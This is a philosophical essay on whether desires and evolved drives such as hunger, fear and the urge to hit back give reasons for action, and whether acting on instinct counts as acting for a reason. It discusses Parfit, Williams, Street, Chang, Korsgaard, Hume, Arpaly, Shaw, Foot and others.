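In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says that a person "almost never" has a reason to do something because it would satisfy a desire. A thirsty person's reason to drink, for example, is the pleasure of quenching the thirst. On Scanlon's account, when we want something, our attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Someone may keep poring over advertisements for new computers while believing that his old one is perfectly good, but this desire doesn't give him a reason to buy one. Scanlon allows that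 what attracts us can matter indirectly. It makes sense to choose a career that appeals from among the many worthwhile ones, but the work itself makes it worth choosing.

On this view, hunger points to reasons to eat but doesn't create them, since food nourishes people whether or not they are hungry. Parfit adds that some reasons wouldn't exist without a desire but still don't come from the desire itself. If someone is hungry, eating will be more pleasant and going without will be distressing and distracting, and these facts give him reasons to eat. This explains why the two kinds of theory usually agree about food.

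Desire-based theories and Parfit's theory can still disagree about how strong a reason is. On most desire-based theories, a reason is as strong as the desire behind it, while on Parfit's its strength depends on how much the desired thing is worth achieving. If a man's craving for salt doubles while his need for it stays the same, his reason to eat salt doubles on those desire-based theories. On Parfit's theory, it grows only as much as the pleasure or relief he would get from eating it.

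Copp and Sobel also argue that reasons based on enjoyment still depend on desire, because enjoying something is partly liking it or wanting it to continue. A value-based theorist can answer that a desire may be a condition of having a reason without being its source. For example, a person must exist to have a reason to eat, but his existence isn't his reason to eat. This answer works for nourishment but is less convincing for pleasure, because without the liking it's hard to say what would provide the reason.

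### Agony and future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known arguments try to show that people have some reasons whatever they want. The simpler one is about agony, and goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony in the future.
2. If all reasons came from present desires, a person who didn't care now about future agony, and wouldn't care after thinking about it with full information, would have no reason to avoid it.
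3. So not all reasons come from present desires.

Someone in agony nearly always wants it to stop, but this doesn't answer the objection to the desire-based theory, because a person who will be in agony next week doesn't have that desire yet. A desire-based theorist could reply that future desires also give reasons. But then a person could have reasons that none of his present motives would lead him to act on, and Williams meant his argument to rule these out.

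Parfit's other argument concerns a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose torture on a Tuesday over a hangnail on a Wednesday. He knows the torture will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is just a division of the calendar. Hume allowed that a false belief could make a desire unreasonable, but this man has no false beliefs. If he is irrational, the fault must lie in the preference itself and not depend on anything else about him, which the philosopher Donald Hubin calls intrinsic irrationality. Parfit thinks the pain of the torture gives the man a reason to choose the hangnail, and the day of the week gives him no reason to choose otherwise.

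Street answers that he has no such reason if his values really are coherent. Part of her defence is to imagine him in detail. If he starts caring about the pain as soon as Tuesday arrives, he is like a series of people in conflict with one another. So she imagines a man called Indy, who stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. Indy bears the pain as a Buddhist monk might bear hot coals, and he no longer seems obviously irrational.

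*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. He suffers less on Tuesdays, so he may simply prefer to have pain on days when it bothers him less. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday from his own calm. To test Parfit's case, we need suffering that feels the same on Tuesdays as on other days. Suppose Indy must choose whether a machine gives him moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday, and that on Tuesday it would first convince him it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

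This seems right about Indy, but Street can still accept the second option. She holds that a coherent person with bizarre values lacks the reasons the rest of us have. She discusses a version of Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun and whose values are consistent. On her view, he has no reason to stop, though other people have excellent reasons to stop him. She can also explain why such people seem irrational to us, since creatures that ignored future injuries one day a week would probably have left fewer descendants. That explanation doesn't show that Parfit is wrong, so we still have to choose between believing that agony gives everyone reasons and believing that it gives reasons only to people who care about it, who in practice are nearly everybody.

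### Chang's middle view

Ruth Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, argues that some reasons come from what is valuable and others from desires. The desires she has in mind are attractions, which someone can feel toward a thing without believing there is any reason to have it. A diabetic, for example, may want a slice of chocolate cake although he knows that he dislikes the taste and that one bite could kill him. Chang distinguishes attractions from urges such as hunger, thirst and sleepiness, which push people without being about anything. It makes sense to ask what reason someone has to want to turn a cartwheel, but not what reason he has to be hungry. On her account, the bare feeling of hunger gives no reason to eat, though wanting a bowl of soup may.

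Chang's first argument uses Buridan's ass, which stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. Suppose it feels drawn to the left bale. If it eats the right-hand one, it seems to go against its reasons, even though the bales are equally good. A value-based theorist may say that it would enjoy the left bale more. Chang replies that because the bales are identical, any extra enjoyment would have to consist in the attraction itself. Some of her opponents partly agree. Joseph Raz grants that if someone has equally good reason to take a banana or a pear but wants the banana, it is irrational to take the pear. Scanlon admits that a whim may sometimes be a reason to take one route home instead of another, though Chris Heathwood notes that he confines this to "special, rather trivial cases".

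Chang thinks the cases are neither special nor always trivial. If what someone feels like eating matters when two restaurants are equally good, it should presumably still matter when one is slightly better. An attraction to philosophy could even give someone most reason to become a philosopher when everything else favours medicine.

Chang also challenges Parfit on likes and dislikes. Some people hate the sound of squeaking chalk, and others don't mind it. The sound is bad for those who hate it only because they dislike it, so the dislike itself seems to be a reason to leave the room. Parfit told her he might have to allow this exception, but thought it wouldn't extend to desires, because people can like or dislike only present sensations, whereas they can also want things in the future. Chang finds this distinction strange, since there is no obvious reason why a state that can be about the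 future should be less able to provide reasons. Tanyi's *Reason and Desire* examines several ways to fit attractions like Chang's into the opposing view, on which desires pass on the reasons behind them but cannot add to them.

Chang's argument is weaker for fear, the example closest to an evolved drive. She is terrified of cockroaches, which she takes to be harmless, and claims that her fear gives her a reason to run away because running will ease it. To rule out other reasons, she supposes that staying wouldn't distract her from anything else. But fear is unpleasant, which gives her a value-based reason to escape it. If we take away the unpleasantness, it isn't clear that what remains is fear.

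### The urge to hit back

If the boy on the platform only tripped, the theories largely agree that the man has no reason to hit him. Williams would say that the man's desire rests on a mistake, and Parfit would say that hitting a boy who did nothing wrong achieves nothing worthwhile. Parfit separates what people have reason to do from what is rational given their beliefs, much as Shaw does, so the man's mistake might make his anger understandable without giving him a reason to act on it.

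Suppose instead that the boy shoved the man deliberately, for a laugh, and that the man calms down quickly and dislikes violence. On the sub-Humean model, he has some reason to hit the boy, though stronger reasons not to. Williams would agree only if the desire survives once the man has thought clearly about what a punch would do. Street would say he has no reason at all if he concludes that a shove doesn't call for a blow. Scanlon and Parfit would count the punch's possible benefits, such as relief or deterring the boy from doing it again, as reasons only so far as they are worth having. On Chang's view, the man's attraction to hitting back counts if what he feels like doing is relevant to the choice. She thinks what we feel like doing is relevant when choosing dinner, but not when choosing between saving one drowning stranger and saving two. She doesn't discuss revenge, but a choice about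 injuring someone looks more like the second case.

In practice, all these theories imply that this man should not hit the boy. They disagree about a different man, who cares more about getting even than about anything else. He knows that the boy could fall under a train and that he himself could go to prison, but neither thought moves him, however long he reflects. Williams would have to say that this man has a reason to hit the boy and none to refrain. Williams could still call him cruel or reckless, but thinks that calling him irrational is a bluff. Street would agree about the man's reasons, and add that everyone else on the platform has reason to hold him back. Parfit and Scanlon would say that the injury to the boy gives the man a reason to refrain, whether or not he cares about it.

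The theories also disagree about the opposite case. Suppose the boy is now shoving the man's small daughter towards the edge, and the man, who is very drunk, feels no anger or alarm and doesn't care what happens to her. A value-based theory implies that the danger to her is a powerful reason for him to step in. Williams could agree that the man has this reason if he would care about her once he was thinking clearly. But if he still wouldn't care, Williams would have to say that the man has no reason to step in.

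None of these verdicts depends on where the anger came from. Suppose a psychologist shows that the man learned his urge to hit back from an older brother, who beat him whenever he didn't fight back, rather than inheriting it. Williams would still ask whether the urge rests on a mistake and whether it survives deliberation, Street would ask whether it fits with the man's other values, and Parfit would ask whether the blow would do any good. Even *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2024), which uses evolutionary theory to explain what reasons are, bases them on the practical natures of rational individuals and their dealings with one another. A desire-based theorist can say that the man's urge gives him some reason because he has it, and a value-based theorist can say that it sometimes points to something worthwhile, but neither can say that it is rational because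 it evolved.

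## Is acting on instinct acting for a reason?

The man on the platform had time to think, since he saw the boy before he wanted to hit him. The walker on the coastal path jumped back from the edge before she had taken in what she saw. The drop was an excellent reason to jump, but people can do what there is reason to do without doing it for that reason. If a gust of wind had blown her back onto the path, she would have been just as safe, but nobody would say that she had acted for a reason, or acted at all. When she turned inland ten minutes later because the cliff edge looked soft, she clearly did act for a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether the jump was more like being blown back or more like turning inland.

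### Kant on what reason is for

Immanuel Kant is the usual authority for setting reason against instinct, yet he thought instinct would be much the better guide to happiness. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued roughly as follows:

1. Every faculty of a living thing is the one best suited to its purpose.
2. Instinct would secure a creature's survival and happiness more reliably than reason does.
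3. So the purpose of reason isn't to make people happy.
4. But nature gave people reason to guide their wills, so it must have some purpose there.
5. That purpose is to produce a will that is good in itself, and not merely good as a means to something else.

In support of premise 2, Kant observed that people who devote a cultivated reason to enjoying life often end up less content. He thought that many of them, if they are honest, come to hate reason and envy people who live closer to instinct.

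Premise 1 is hard to accept now. Natural selection keeps whatever works tolerably well, and a faculty can survive because it helps where another fails. Premise 2 is doubtful too. Instinct would lead the thirsty patient to drink an hour before her operation, and she needs reason to understand the surgeon's warning. A defender of evolved drives might still like premise 2 but would find it awkward to rely on Kant, who didn't think that serving happiness gives an act moral worth. Most people take anxious care of their lives because they want to live, and he held that this care has no moral worth, although duty requires it. He did find moral worth in the motive of someone in hopeless grief who wishes for death but stays alive because he thinks he ought to. He didn't, however, call people irrational for staying alive because they enjoy living.

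### Stepping back from an impulse

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea that an impulse can't settle what a person does, but doesn't rely on nature's purposes. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she starts from the fact that human beings can attend to their own desires. An animal's attention is fixed on the world, so it pursues what it wants. A person who has an impulse can "back up and bring that impulse into view". It then no longer dominates her, and she has to decide whether it is really a reason to act. Korsgaard concludes that the word "reason" refers to a kind of success in reflection. In *The Activity of Reason* (2009), she suggests defining a reason as a ground of belief or action that the person has endorsed.

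In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) points out that the smell of a baking pie can make someone salivate or go to the kitchen, but that only going to the kitchen is an action, because she takes the pie to make going there appropriate. Similarly, a cat chasing a mouse is not just a machine, because it sees small scurrying things as things to chase. Korsgaard calls such connections between what an animal perceives and how it responds instincts, even when the animal has learned them. For example, a puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive comes to see both as things to avoid. A rational animal can also notice the connection and ask whether it should act on it.

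It is hard to say where the questioning of our inclinations should stop. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer, a convinced follower of Hume, who could gain by a secret injustice. The lawyer disapproves of injustice only because it usually does harm, and this time it won't, so she decides to ignore her disapproval. But Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should trust her inclination towards what is useful. Korsgaard's answer, following Kant, is that a person has to choose a principle that she can regard as a law for herself. It might be to act on the desire of the moment, to look after her own interests over a lifetime, or to act only as all rational beings could agree to act. Korsgaard admits that this argument alone doesn't show which principle to choose, and that she needs a further argument to reach morality.

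Someone who resolves always to follow his evolved drives has adopted a principle of this kind. If he could keep endorsing it, his drives would give him reasons in Korsgaard's sense. But those reasons would come from his endorsement, so a passion for stamps would also give him reasons if he endorsed it. He would also struggle to keep endorsing the principle, since his drives sometimes conflict.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. He called a creature without such wishes a "wanton", and he thought that animals and very young children are wantons. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it, though he usually does. The other, a wanton, may also want to avoid the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on, so he acts on the stronger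 one. He may reason very well about how to get the drug, so he can be instrumentally rational without ever asking whether he should want it.

Korsgaard doubts that an adult human being can be a wanton, someone who acts on each desire as it comes. She argues that such a person must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason, which commits him to a principle. This seems true of a man who has thought about his desires and decided to let them rule him. It is less clearly true of a man who never thinks about them, because being able to reflect is different from reflecting. Korsgaard herself writes that the mind needs a reason "at least as long as it reflects", and the walker was not reflecting when she jumped.

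In *Feeling Like It* (2021), Tamar Schapiro, another Kantian, examines the moment when someone feels like doing something but hasn't yet decided whether to do it. People don't choose their inclinations, yet acting on an inclination is something they do, unlike falling over when somebody pushes them. Schapiro concludes that an inclination is the activity of an instinctive part of the mind, an "inner animal", rather than a blind force or a piece of reasoning. This part is already pursuing something before the person decides. The person can turn its impulse into something they find worth doing, as when someone with a thirst for revenge writes a ballad, or they can let it carry them along. Schapiro thinks people are tempted to give in because doing so lets them escape the burden of deciding.

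Schapiro's account describes temptation well, but leaves it unclear what the instinctive part contributes. If a person can channel a thirst for revenge into writing a ballad, the impulse seems to supply only energy. If it pushes her towards revenge in particular, Schapiro has to explain how a mind that doesn't understand reasons can influence one that decides by them.

### Hume's "unintelligible instinct"

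Hume rejected the contrast on which these accounts depend. In *Of the reason of animals*, a section of the *Treatise*, he proposed that any explanation of something people and animals both do should fit both. A dog avoids fires and precipices, and expects punishment when it hears anger in its master's voice, but it surely hasn't worked through an argument that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought that people don't rely on such an argument either. Once they have often seen two things together, seeing one makes them expect the other. He concluded that reason is "nothing but a wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls".

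Hume gives an example close to the walker's. A traveller comes to a river and stops. He knows from experience that he would sink and suffocate, but he doesn't pause to recall that experience. Hume writes, "The custom operates before we have time for reflection." In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he added that nature could hardly have left something so important to slow and uncertain argument, and that even philosophers don't rely on argument in daily life.

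If stopping at the river is reasonable, an act can be reasonable without reflection. But that doesn't show that every instinct is rational. The instinct that Hume identifies with reason is a general habit of learning from experience, so the expectations it produces change when experience does. He says that if a dog is beaten after one signal for a while and then after another, it will come to fear the second instead. He distinguishes this habit from the instinct by which a bird builds a nest and sits on its eggs, which improves little or not at all with practice. The nesting instinct is closer to what most people mean by an evolved drive.

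Hume also recognised that the habit can mislead. A man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles when he looks down, though he knows the cage will hold. Heights have so often meant danger that they frighten him even when he is safe. Hume thought people could correct such responses by applying general rules about which features of a situation matter. He said that wise people usually follow the correction and most others follow the first impression. So Hume also allows for something like stepping back, but he explains it as one set of habits correcting another.

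Korsgaard can accept much of this. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she speculates that people first became able to govern themselves by turning the instincts for dominance inwards. But she insists that being moved by the thought that one ought to do something is a distinctive form of motivation. An ape and a person may both help a companion, but she thinks only the person can help out of a belief that they should. Her position is compatible with Hume's account of how people learn to avoid rivers, but not with his view that reflection has no special authority over habit.

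### Responding to reasons without deliberating

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012) that acting for a reason doesn't always require deliberating first. People often deliberate for a reason, such as the difficulty of a decision. If they could respond to reasons only by deliberating, they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. They must therefore be able to respond to some reasons directly. Peter Railton, in *How to Engage Reason* (2004), raises a similar regress for the idea that a person must endorse or accept a reason before acting on it. Korsgaard tries to avoid this regress with the idea that a person gives a law to herself, but she still has to explain how the person can adopt that law for a reason.

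Arpaly's best example is Emily, a student who believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and unhappy, and one day she quits on what seems to her a foolish impulse. In fact her feelings are responses to things that make the programme wrong for her, although she doesn't recognise their importance. Arpaly holds that Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would by following her own judgement. A follower of Korsgaard can reply that Emily fails by her own standards, since Korsgaard thinks there is a sense in which people ought to do what they believe they ought to do, even when they are mistaken. Both points may be true, because Emily has good reasons to leave but acts against her own judgement.

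Emily was right by more than accident if her unhappiness depended on the features of the programme that made it wrong for her, so that she would have been happier in one that suited her. If she had left because she was short of sleep, she would have been merely lucky. Railton argues in later work that emotions such as fear often meet this condition, because they belong to a system that keeps estimating risks and benefits and revises its estimates as results come in. The greylag goose's egg-rolling fails it, at least at the end, because the goose continues the rolling motion after the egg is gone.

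Acting for a reason takes more than sensitivity to the facts, though. Pupils narrow in bright light and widen in the dark, but nobody narrows their pupils for a reason. Arpaly and Schroeder would add that what moves the person has to connect with something she wants or cares about. This seems reasonable, but it makes the boundary vague, because some fast movements, such as blinking when a fly comes near, serve what people want without being actions.

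### Tearing up a photograph

Some emotional acts don't seem to aim at anything. In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse describes a woman who hates another woman so much that she tears at her photograph and gouges out the eyes. She does it on purpose, but she doesn't believe it will hurt her rival, and she isn't trying to achieve anything further by it. Jumping for joy and ruffling a child's hair out of affection are similar. Hursthouse calls these acts "arational" because the person has no further purpose and need not be making any mistake.

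She was arguing against the theory that every intentional act results from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Michael Smith defended the theory by replying that the woman wants to scratch out the eyes in the photograph and believes that what she is doing will achieve that. This is true, but it leaves us as puzzled as if we had heard that a man wants a saucer of mud. The only answer to what the woman sees in scratching out the eyes is that she is furious, which explains the act but doesn't make it look worth doing.

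If Hursthouse is right, some instinctive behaviour is neither rational nor irrational. There can still be reasons for and against an arational act. The woman may feel better afterwards, which counts a little in its favour, though she didn't do it to feel better. If the picture is the only one the rival's parents have, she has a strong reason to leave it alone.

### Choices that are partly instinctive

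The psychologist Vinod Goel thinks that many deliberate choices are also partly instinctive. In *Reason and less*, Goel (2014) calls a choice "rational" if someone makes it deliberately and for a reason, good or bad. A young lion that takes over a pride and kills its cubs isn't rational in this sense. Killing them brings the females back into heat, so he can father his own cubs, but he doesn't work this out. A man who chooses a partner with small children does think about his choice. Yet step-parents mistreat children much more often than biological parents do, and Goel infers that an inherited reluctance to raise other people's offspring influences the man without determining what he does. He calls this "adulterated rationality". He thinks particular cues trigger instinctive biases that skew people's reasoning, and that they skew it more when people choose a mate than when they calculate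 the launch of a satellite.

Goel's case rests on other people's findings. Besides the research on step-parents, he cites a study in which shifts in the timbre of candidates' voices during debates predicted the winners of American presidential elections. He also cites a finding that white men over six feet four inches tall made up 3 per cent of the American population but 30 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies.

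These findings don't establish that instincts are at work. The figure about height comes from a 1995 magazine article, when white men were roughly two-fifths of Americans and held nearly all of these jobs. Being white and male therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of about 4 for height. Some of that may come from growing up in a prosperous family, which helps people grow tall and succeed in business. Step-families may also differ from other families in ways unrelated to instinct, such as how recently the adults met the children.

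Goel is more persuasive about the form that any such influence must take. Nobody hires a tall man without a medical degree as a doctor over a short man who has one, so the bias doesn't completely override qualifications. People are also unaware of the bias. Employers choosing between two similarly qualified applicants often choose the more attractive one, then explain the choice by the applicant's qualifications. Goel thinks this explanation is usually partly true, since the qualifications did matter.

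The idea that people test their impulses by reflecting on them faces a problem, because a person can't step back from an impulse she doesn't notice. Korsgaard doesn't assume that people know their own minds perfectly, but the problem remains. An employer may sincerely endorse hiring the best candidate while a handsome face influences her choice without her noticing. Reflection can still help her indirectly. If she learns that employers generally have this bias, she can ask a colleague to remove the photographs from the applications.

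### Drives that people cannot help

Goel also suggests that some people's instinctive reactions are unusually strong, so the same effort at self-control achieves less for them. But someone who can't help having an urge can often avoid acting on it, as the patient can with her thirst, so the fact that an urge is involuntary doesn't make it rational to act on it. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a reply to Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel points out that people can't choose everything they notice about themselves. Nobody can decide whether to be mortal, though they may have to decide how to feel about it. Nagel thinks that people face a choice only about their beliefs, acts and intentions.

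Suppose someone really can't stop himself from acting. A man with a severe compulsion, for example, washes his hands until they bleed. If his inability to stop made the washing rational, he would have good reason to injure his hands, which he himself would deny. The same reasoning would justify a heroin addict's next dose, or acting on any other irresistible urge, evolved or not.

A defender could appeal to the principle that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. If the man can't stop washing, it isn't true that he ought to stop. But that doesn't give him a reason to continue. Similarly, someone falling off a roof can't stop falling, so he has no duty to stop, but he still has no reason to fall.

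Inability often excuses people, but not always. Frankfurt rejected the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. As Greenspan explains, his counterexamples involve people who act for their own reasons and don't know that other causes would have made them do the same thing anyway. For example, the man on the platform might hit the boy out of spite, when a seizure would have thrown his arm out and struck the boy just as hard if he had hesitated for another second. He couldn't have avoided hitting the boy, but he is still to blame. Frankfurt thought that inability excuses someone only when it is the whole explanation of what he did. So the more completely inability explains an act, the stronger the excuse, but the less the person acted for a reason. Someone who excuses himself by saying that a drive alone made him act is giving up the claim that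 he acted rationally.

Korsgaard describes the same conflict using the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority. Reflection doesn't always have the power to control what people do, but the guilt and regret they feel when they ignore it show that they accept its authority. An irresistible craving has power without authority. If the thirsty patient suspects that she won't be able to hold out for an hour, she can plan around the craving's power: while she still wants to be stopped, she can ask a nurse to take the glass away.

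### Back to the ledge

On Korsgaard's account, if the walker's jump was a startle, it was no more an action than salivating at a pie. If she saw the drop as something to get away from, it was the kind of action that animals perform, but she hadn't yet endorsed the impulse. She would endorse it that evening, but she can't have acted on approval that came several hours later, so it is hard for Korsgaard to say that she jumped for a reason. Schapiro's theory hardly applies, because there was no moment when the walker felt like jumping but hadn't yet decided whether to. Frankfurt wouldn't call her a wanton because of one jump, since she may well want her fear to move her when she is near a cliff, whereas the parachutist wants not to be moved by fear.

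Hume would compare a walker who jumps back from a cliff edge to the traveller at the river. For Arpaly and Railton, too, she can jump for a reason without thinking about it, provided that her fear responds to danger and she wants to live. This account seems better because she would not have moved if the path had continued. A reaction like the goose's, which ignored what was in front of her, would not have protected her. She would act arationally only if she swore at the cliff and kicked a stone over it once she was safe.

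Korsgaard's account fits the rest of the afternoon better, because the walker then has time to ask whether to keep obeying her fear. On a glass platform that she knows is safe, she may tremble like the man in the cage and cross anyway. If a child has slipped on to the shelf below the edge, her fear will still make her want to keep away, whatever happens to the child. She can take the child into account only by standing back from her fear and asking whether to act on it.

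## Can the biological function of a desire make it a guide to good reasons?

The walker's fear served her well at the cliff edge because it responded to the drop. Some philosophers think this was more than luck. Fear spread because it moved animals away from danger, and hunger spread because it moved them to eat, so following these drives may be like trusting one's eyes. A defender of evolved drives can argue that a drive's history made it good at picking out things there is reason to do, without claiming that the history itself justifies acting on the drive.

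A hungry man walking through a market sees ripe strawberries and wants them. At the next stall he sees fudge and wants that too. Both desires come from the same inherited liking for sweet things, so anyone who treats the first as a guide to good reasons has to decide whether the second is one too.

### What a desire is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Larry Wright (1973) and Ruth Millikan (1984) explained the difference in terms of history. Roughly, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why it exists. Our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept them alive to have children with hearts, while the noise didn't help them survive or reproduce. Philosophers call this kind of function etiological because it depends on what caused the thing to exist.

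On this definition, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so a doctor can say that it is failing without asking what anybody wants. This isn't a judgement of value. For example, a tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping its host's gut, but that gives nobody a reason to help them grip.

A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan points out that a sperm's function is to fertilise an egg, although nearly all sperm fail. She uses "Normal", with a capital, for the conditions in which a thing's predecessors did what explains its existence, however rare those conditions were. So even if the function of hunger is to get people fed, we need a further argument to show that hunger is a reliable guide to what they should eat.

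### Desires as appearances

Many inherited dispositions have nothing to do with reasons. Gregory (2018), in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, describes a woman called Evita who squints in bright light, gets sleepy in the afternoon and wants adventure. Her desire for adventure can make it rational for her to climb the Alps. But if a desire is just another disposition to behave in a certain way, it is hard to see why it can make an action rational when a disposition to squint cannot.

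Dennis Stampe gave an influential answer in his 1987 article *The Authority of Desire*. In his summary on PhilPeople's *Dennis Stampe* page, he asks whether practical reasoning can ever begin from a desire, and expects to show that if it can, it can begin from nothing else. He compares desire with perception. When someone sees a red wall, it looks red to her, and that makes it rational for her to believe it is red. When she wants something, Stampe thought, it seems to her that having it would be good, and that makes it rational for her to pursue it, though she can doubt this appearance just as she can doubt that the wall is red.

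Gregory objects that appearances support beliefs, not actions. If desires were appearances of goodness, "because I want to see it" would be a good answer to "why do you think the film is good?", and it isn't. He adds that once someone has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, their apparent lengths have no bearing on how she should bet on which is longer. He also argues that desires can be irrational, whereas appearances can't. It would be irrational to prefer the train to the plane, the plane to staying at home, and staying at home to the train. But if one picture looked better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, nobody would call the viewer irrational.

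Gregory's alternative is that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. Shaw replies with the case of Tom, who loves chocolate and is looking at a dry cake with a lavish chocolate coating. A scientist alters Tom so that chocolate will hurt him and give him no pleasure, then tells him so, and Tom believes it. The coating was the only thing in the cake's favour, so Tom no longer believes he has any reason to eat it, but he still feels drawn to it. Shaw also thinks Gregory's theory is too demanding to account for children's desires. A small girl who wants ice cream may have no concept of a reason, yet her desire seems to make choosing ice cream sensible in just the way an adult's would.

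### Shaw's account

Shaw wants to keep Stampe's comparison with perception without saying that a hungry person has thoughts about goodness or reasons. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The mechanisms that produce basic desires exist because they moved our ancestors to eat, drink, flee, mate and so on.
2. So their function is to move people to do these things.
3. People have prudential reasons, meaning reasons that concern their own good, to do these things.
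4. So the mechanisms have the function of moving people to do what they have some reason to do, and they form the basis of a competence for recognising those reasons.
5. If this competence makes someone inclined to treat a fact as a reason, the fact is an apparent reason for her.
6. So a basic desire gives a person an apparent reason, and acting on it is rational unless something defeats that reason.

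A competence is a disposition to succeed at something, like an archer's skill at hitting targets. Each part of the system contributes to the larger job, as the tongue's backward roll contributes to swallowing. The mechanisms produce lasting desires, such as a sweet tooth. When the man sees the strawberries in the market, the sight of them and his sweet tooth together make him want them. That desire keeps drawing his attention to their plump red flesh, or to memories of how strawberries taste, and it inclines him to give those features some weight when deciding what to do. So his apparent reason for eating them is that they are plump and red, and he needn't think about his desire, his health or his ancestors.

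Shaw can now answer Gregory's complaint that appearances support only beliefs. Perception leads to belief, and both have the function of representing things accurately. Desire likewise leads to intention, and both have the function of moving people to do what is good for them.

The theory also explains what might be special about evolved thirst. Ordinary thirst comes from the system doing its job, unlike thirst caused by a mouth-drying medicine. However, the theory favors evolved drives over acquired ones less than this suggests. Shaw thinks the mechanisms also produce new desires, for example by learning which things bring rewards, and that these desires keep an indirect connection with the original functions. A desire for money could then come from the same competence as a desire for fruit.

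Shaw's claim is much weaker than the claim that evolved drives are always rational. The support that a desire gives is defeasible, and it holds only if the person is suitably sensitive to whatever would weaken her reasons. Someone who reaches absent-mindedly for coffee may not meet this condition, and Tom would not meet it if he ate the cake. The theory covers only apparent reasons, and only those to do with a person's own good. Shaw leaves open whether reasons ultimately depend on desires.

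### Does the history do any work?

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) denies that desire aims at getting things right as belief does. A believer and a daydreamer both treat something as true, but the believer is disposed to give it up if the evidence goes against it. That is why beliefs, unlike fantasies, can justify other beliefs. Velleman thinks desire is like fantasy in this respect. People can't want what they think is impossible or already have, so desire has to track what is attainable, but he sees no reason to think it must also track what is good. He allows that having a desire can give someone a reason to act, but denies that being moved by the desire amounts to being guided by a justification.

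Shaw's theory provides the ground that Velleman couldn't find, at least for bodily drives. Hunger usually rises when the body is short of food and falls after a meal, and natural selection explains why. But hunger tracks something good for the man only because food is good for him, which is step 3. Shaw openly assumes step 3 without arguing for it.

The history may matter less to the theory than it seems. Suppose, as in Donald Davidson's thought experiment, that lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of the man in the market. The copy has no ancestors, so on the etiological account none of his organs or desires has a function. He still wants the strawberries, and they nourish him just as well. It would be odd to say that the man eats them rationally and the copy doesn't. If both are rational, what matters is that their desires generally lead them to things that are good for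 them, and the man's ancestry is evidence that his do.

McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, gives some desires more authority than Shaw does and others less. In one example, Ruth is on a long flight with aching legs, wants to stretch them into the aisle, and does so straight away. McCormack thinks Ruth's desire can give her conclusive knowledge that relief is a reason to stretch, because she is aware of something of value. But other desires are illusions of value, and a person may treat them as counting for nothing. If that is right, even the weak reading of the claim about evolved drives fails, since some episodes of an evolved drive would give no reason to act.

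Hurley's doctoral dissertation, *The Practical Given* (1988), argues against Stampe that no desire can provide a reason just because someone has it. The person must also rationally endorse it in light of other things she endorses. This requirement seems too demanding for Ruth, who doesn't need to examine her wish to stretch before acting on it. It is more plausible when someone has grounds for doubt, as Tom does.

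### A standard in evolution or in human life

Felis offers a way to support step 3. He argues that Aristotle, Kant and Mill all moved from facts to values by identifying something of intrinsic value to every human being, and he proposes to do the same with biology. On his view, what is valuable to an organism is in effect whatever benefits its fitness. Selection for helping relatives and returning favours makes some other organisms valuable to it, and in people, cultural selection extends this, in a certain respect, to everyone. He doesn't think we can infer that every inherited instinct is good. He grants that finding an instinct for fairness in people, monkeys and dogs does nothing to show that fairness is good.

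But a drive can increase an organism's fitness without being good for the organism. A male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they are mating. The biologist Maydianne Andrade found that males who are eaten by their mates father more offspring than males who escape. The drive performs its function even though it kills the male. Being eaten is probably not good for a spider, if anything can be, and it is even less likely to be good for a person.

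The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson look for the standard in how a species lives, not in how it evolved. Thompson pointed to statements such as "the wolf hunts in packs" and "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". These describe a form of life and need not hold for most members of the species, since many mayflies die before they can breed. They also let us call a particular creature defective. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot gives the example of a wolf that shares the kill but takes no part in the hunt. She thought that people need cooperation and trust as wolves need the pack, and that a person who breaks promises is therefore defective too. She distinguished a feature's function in a creature's life from its evolutionary history.

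This standard helps with the fudge as well as the strawberries. Eating is part of living well for humans, so there is reason to eat, but the fudge can be judged by its place in the man's life now. Foot's view also doesn't imply that whatever most people do is good. Most adults have had tooth decay, but decay has no role in how humans live.

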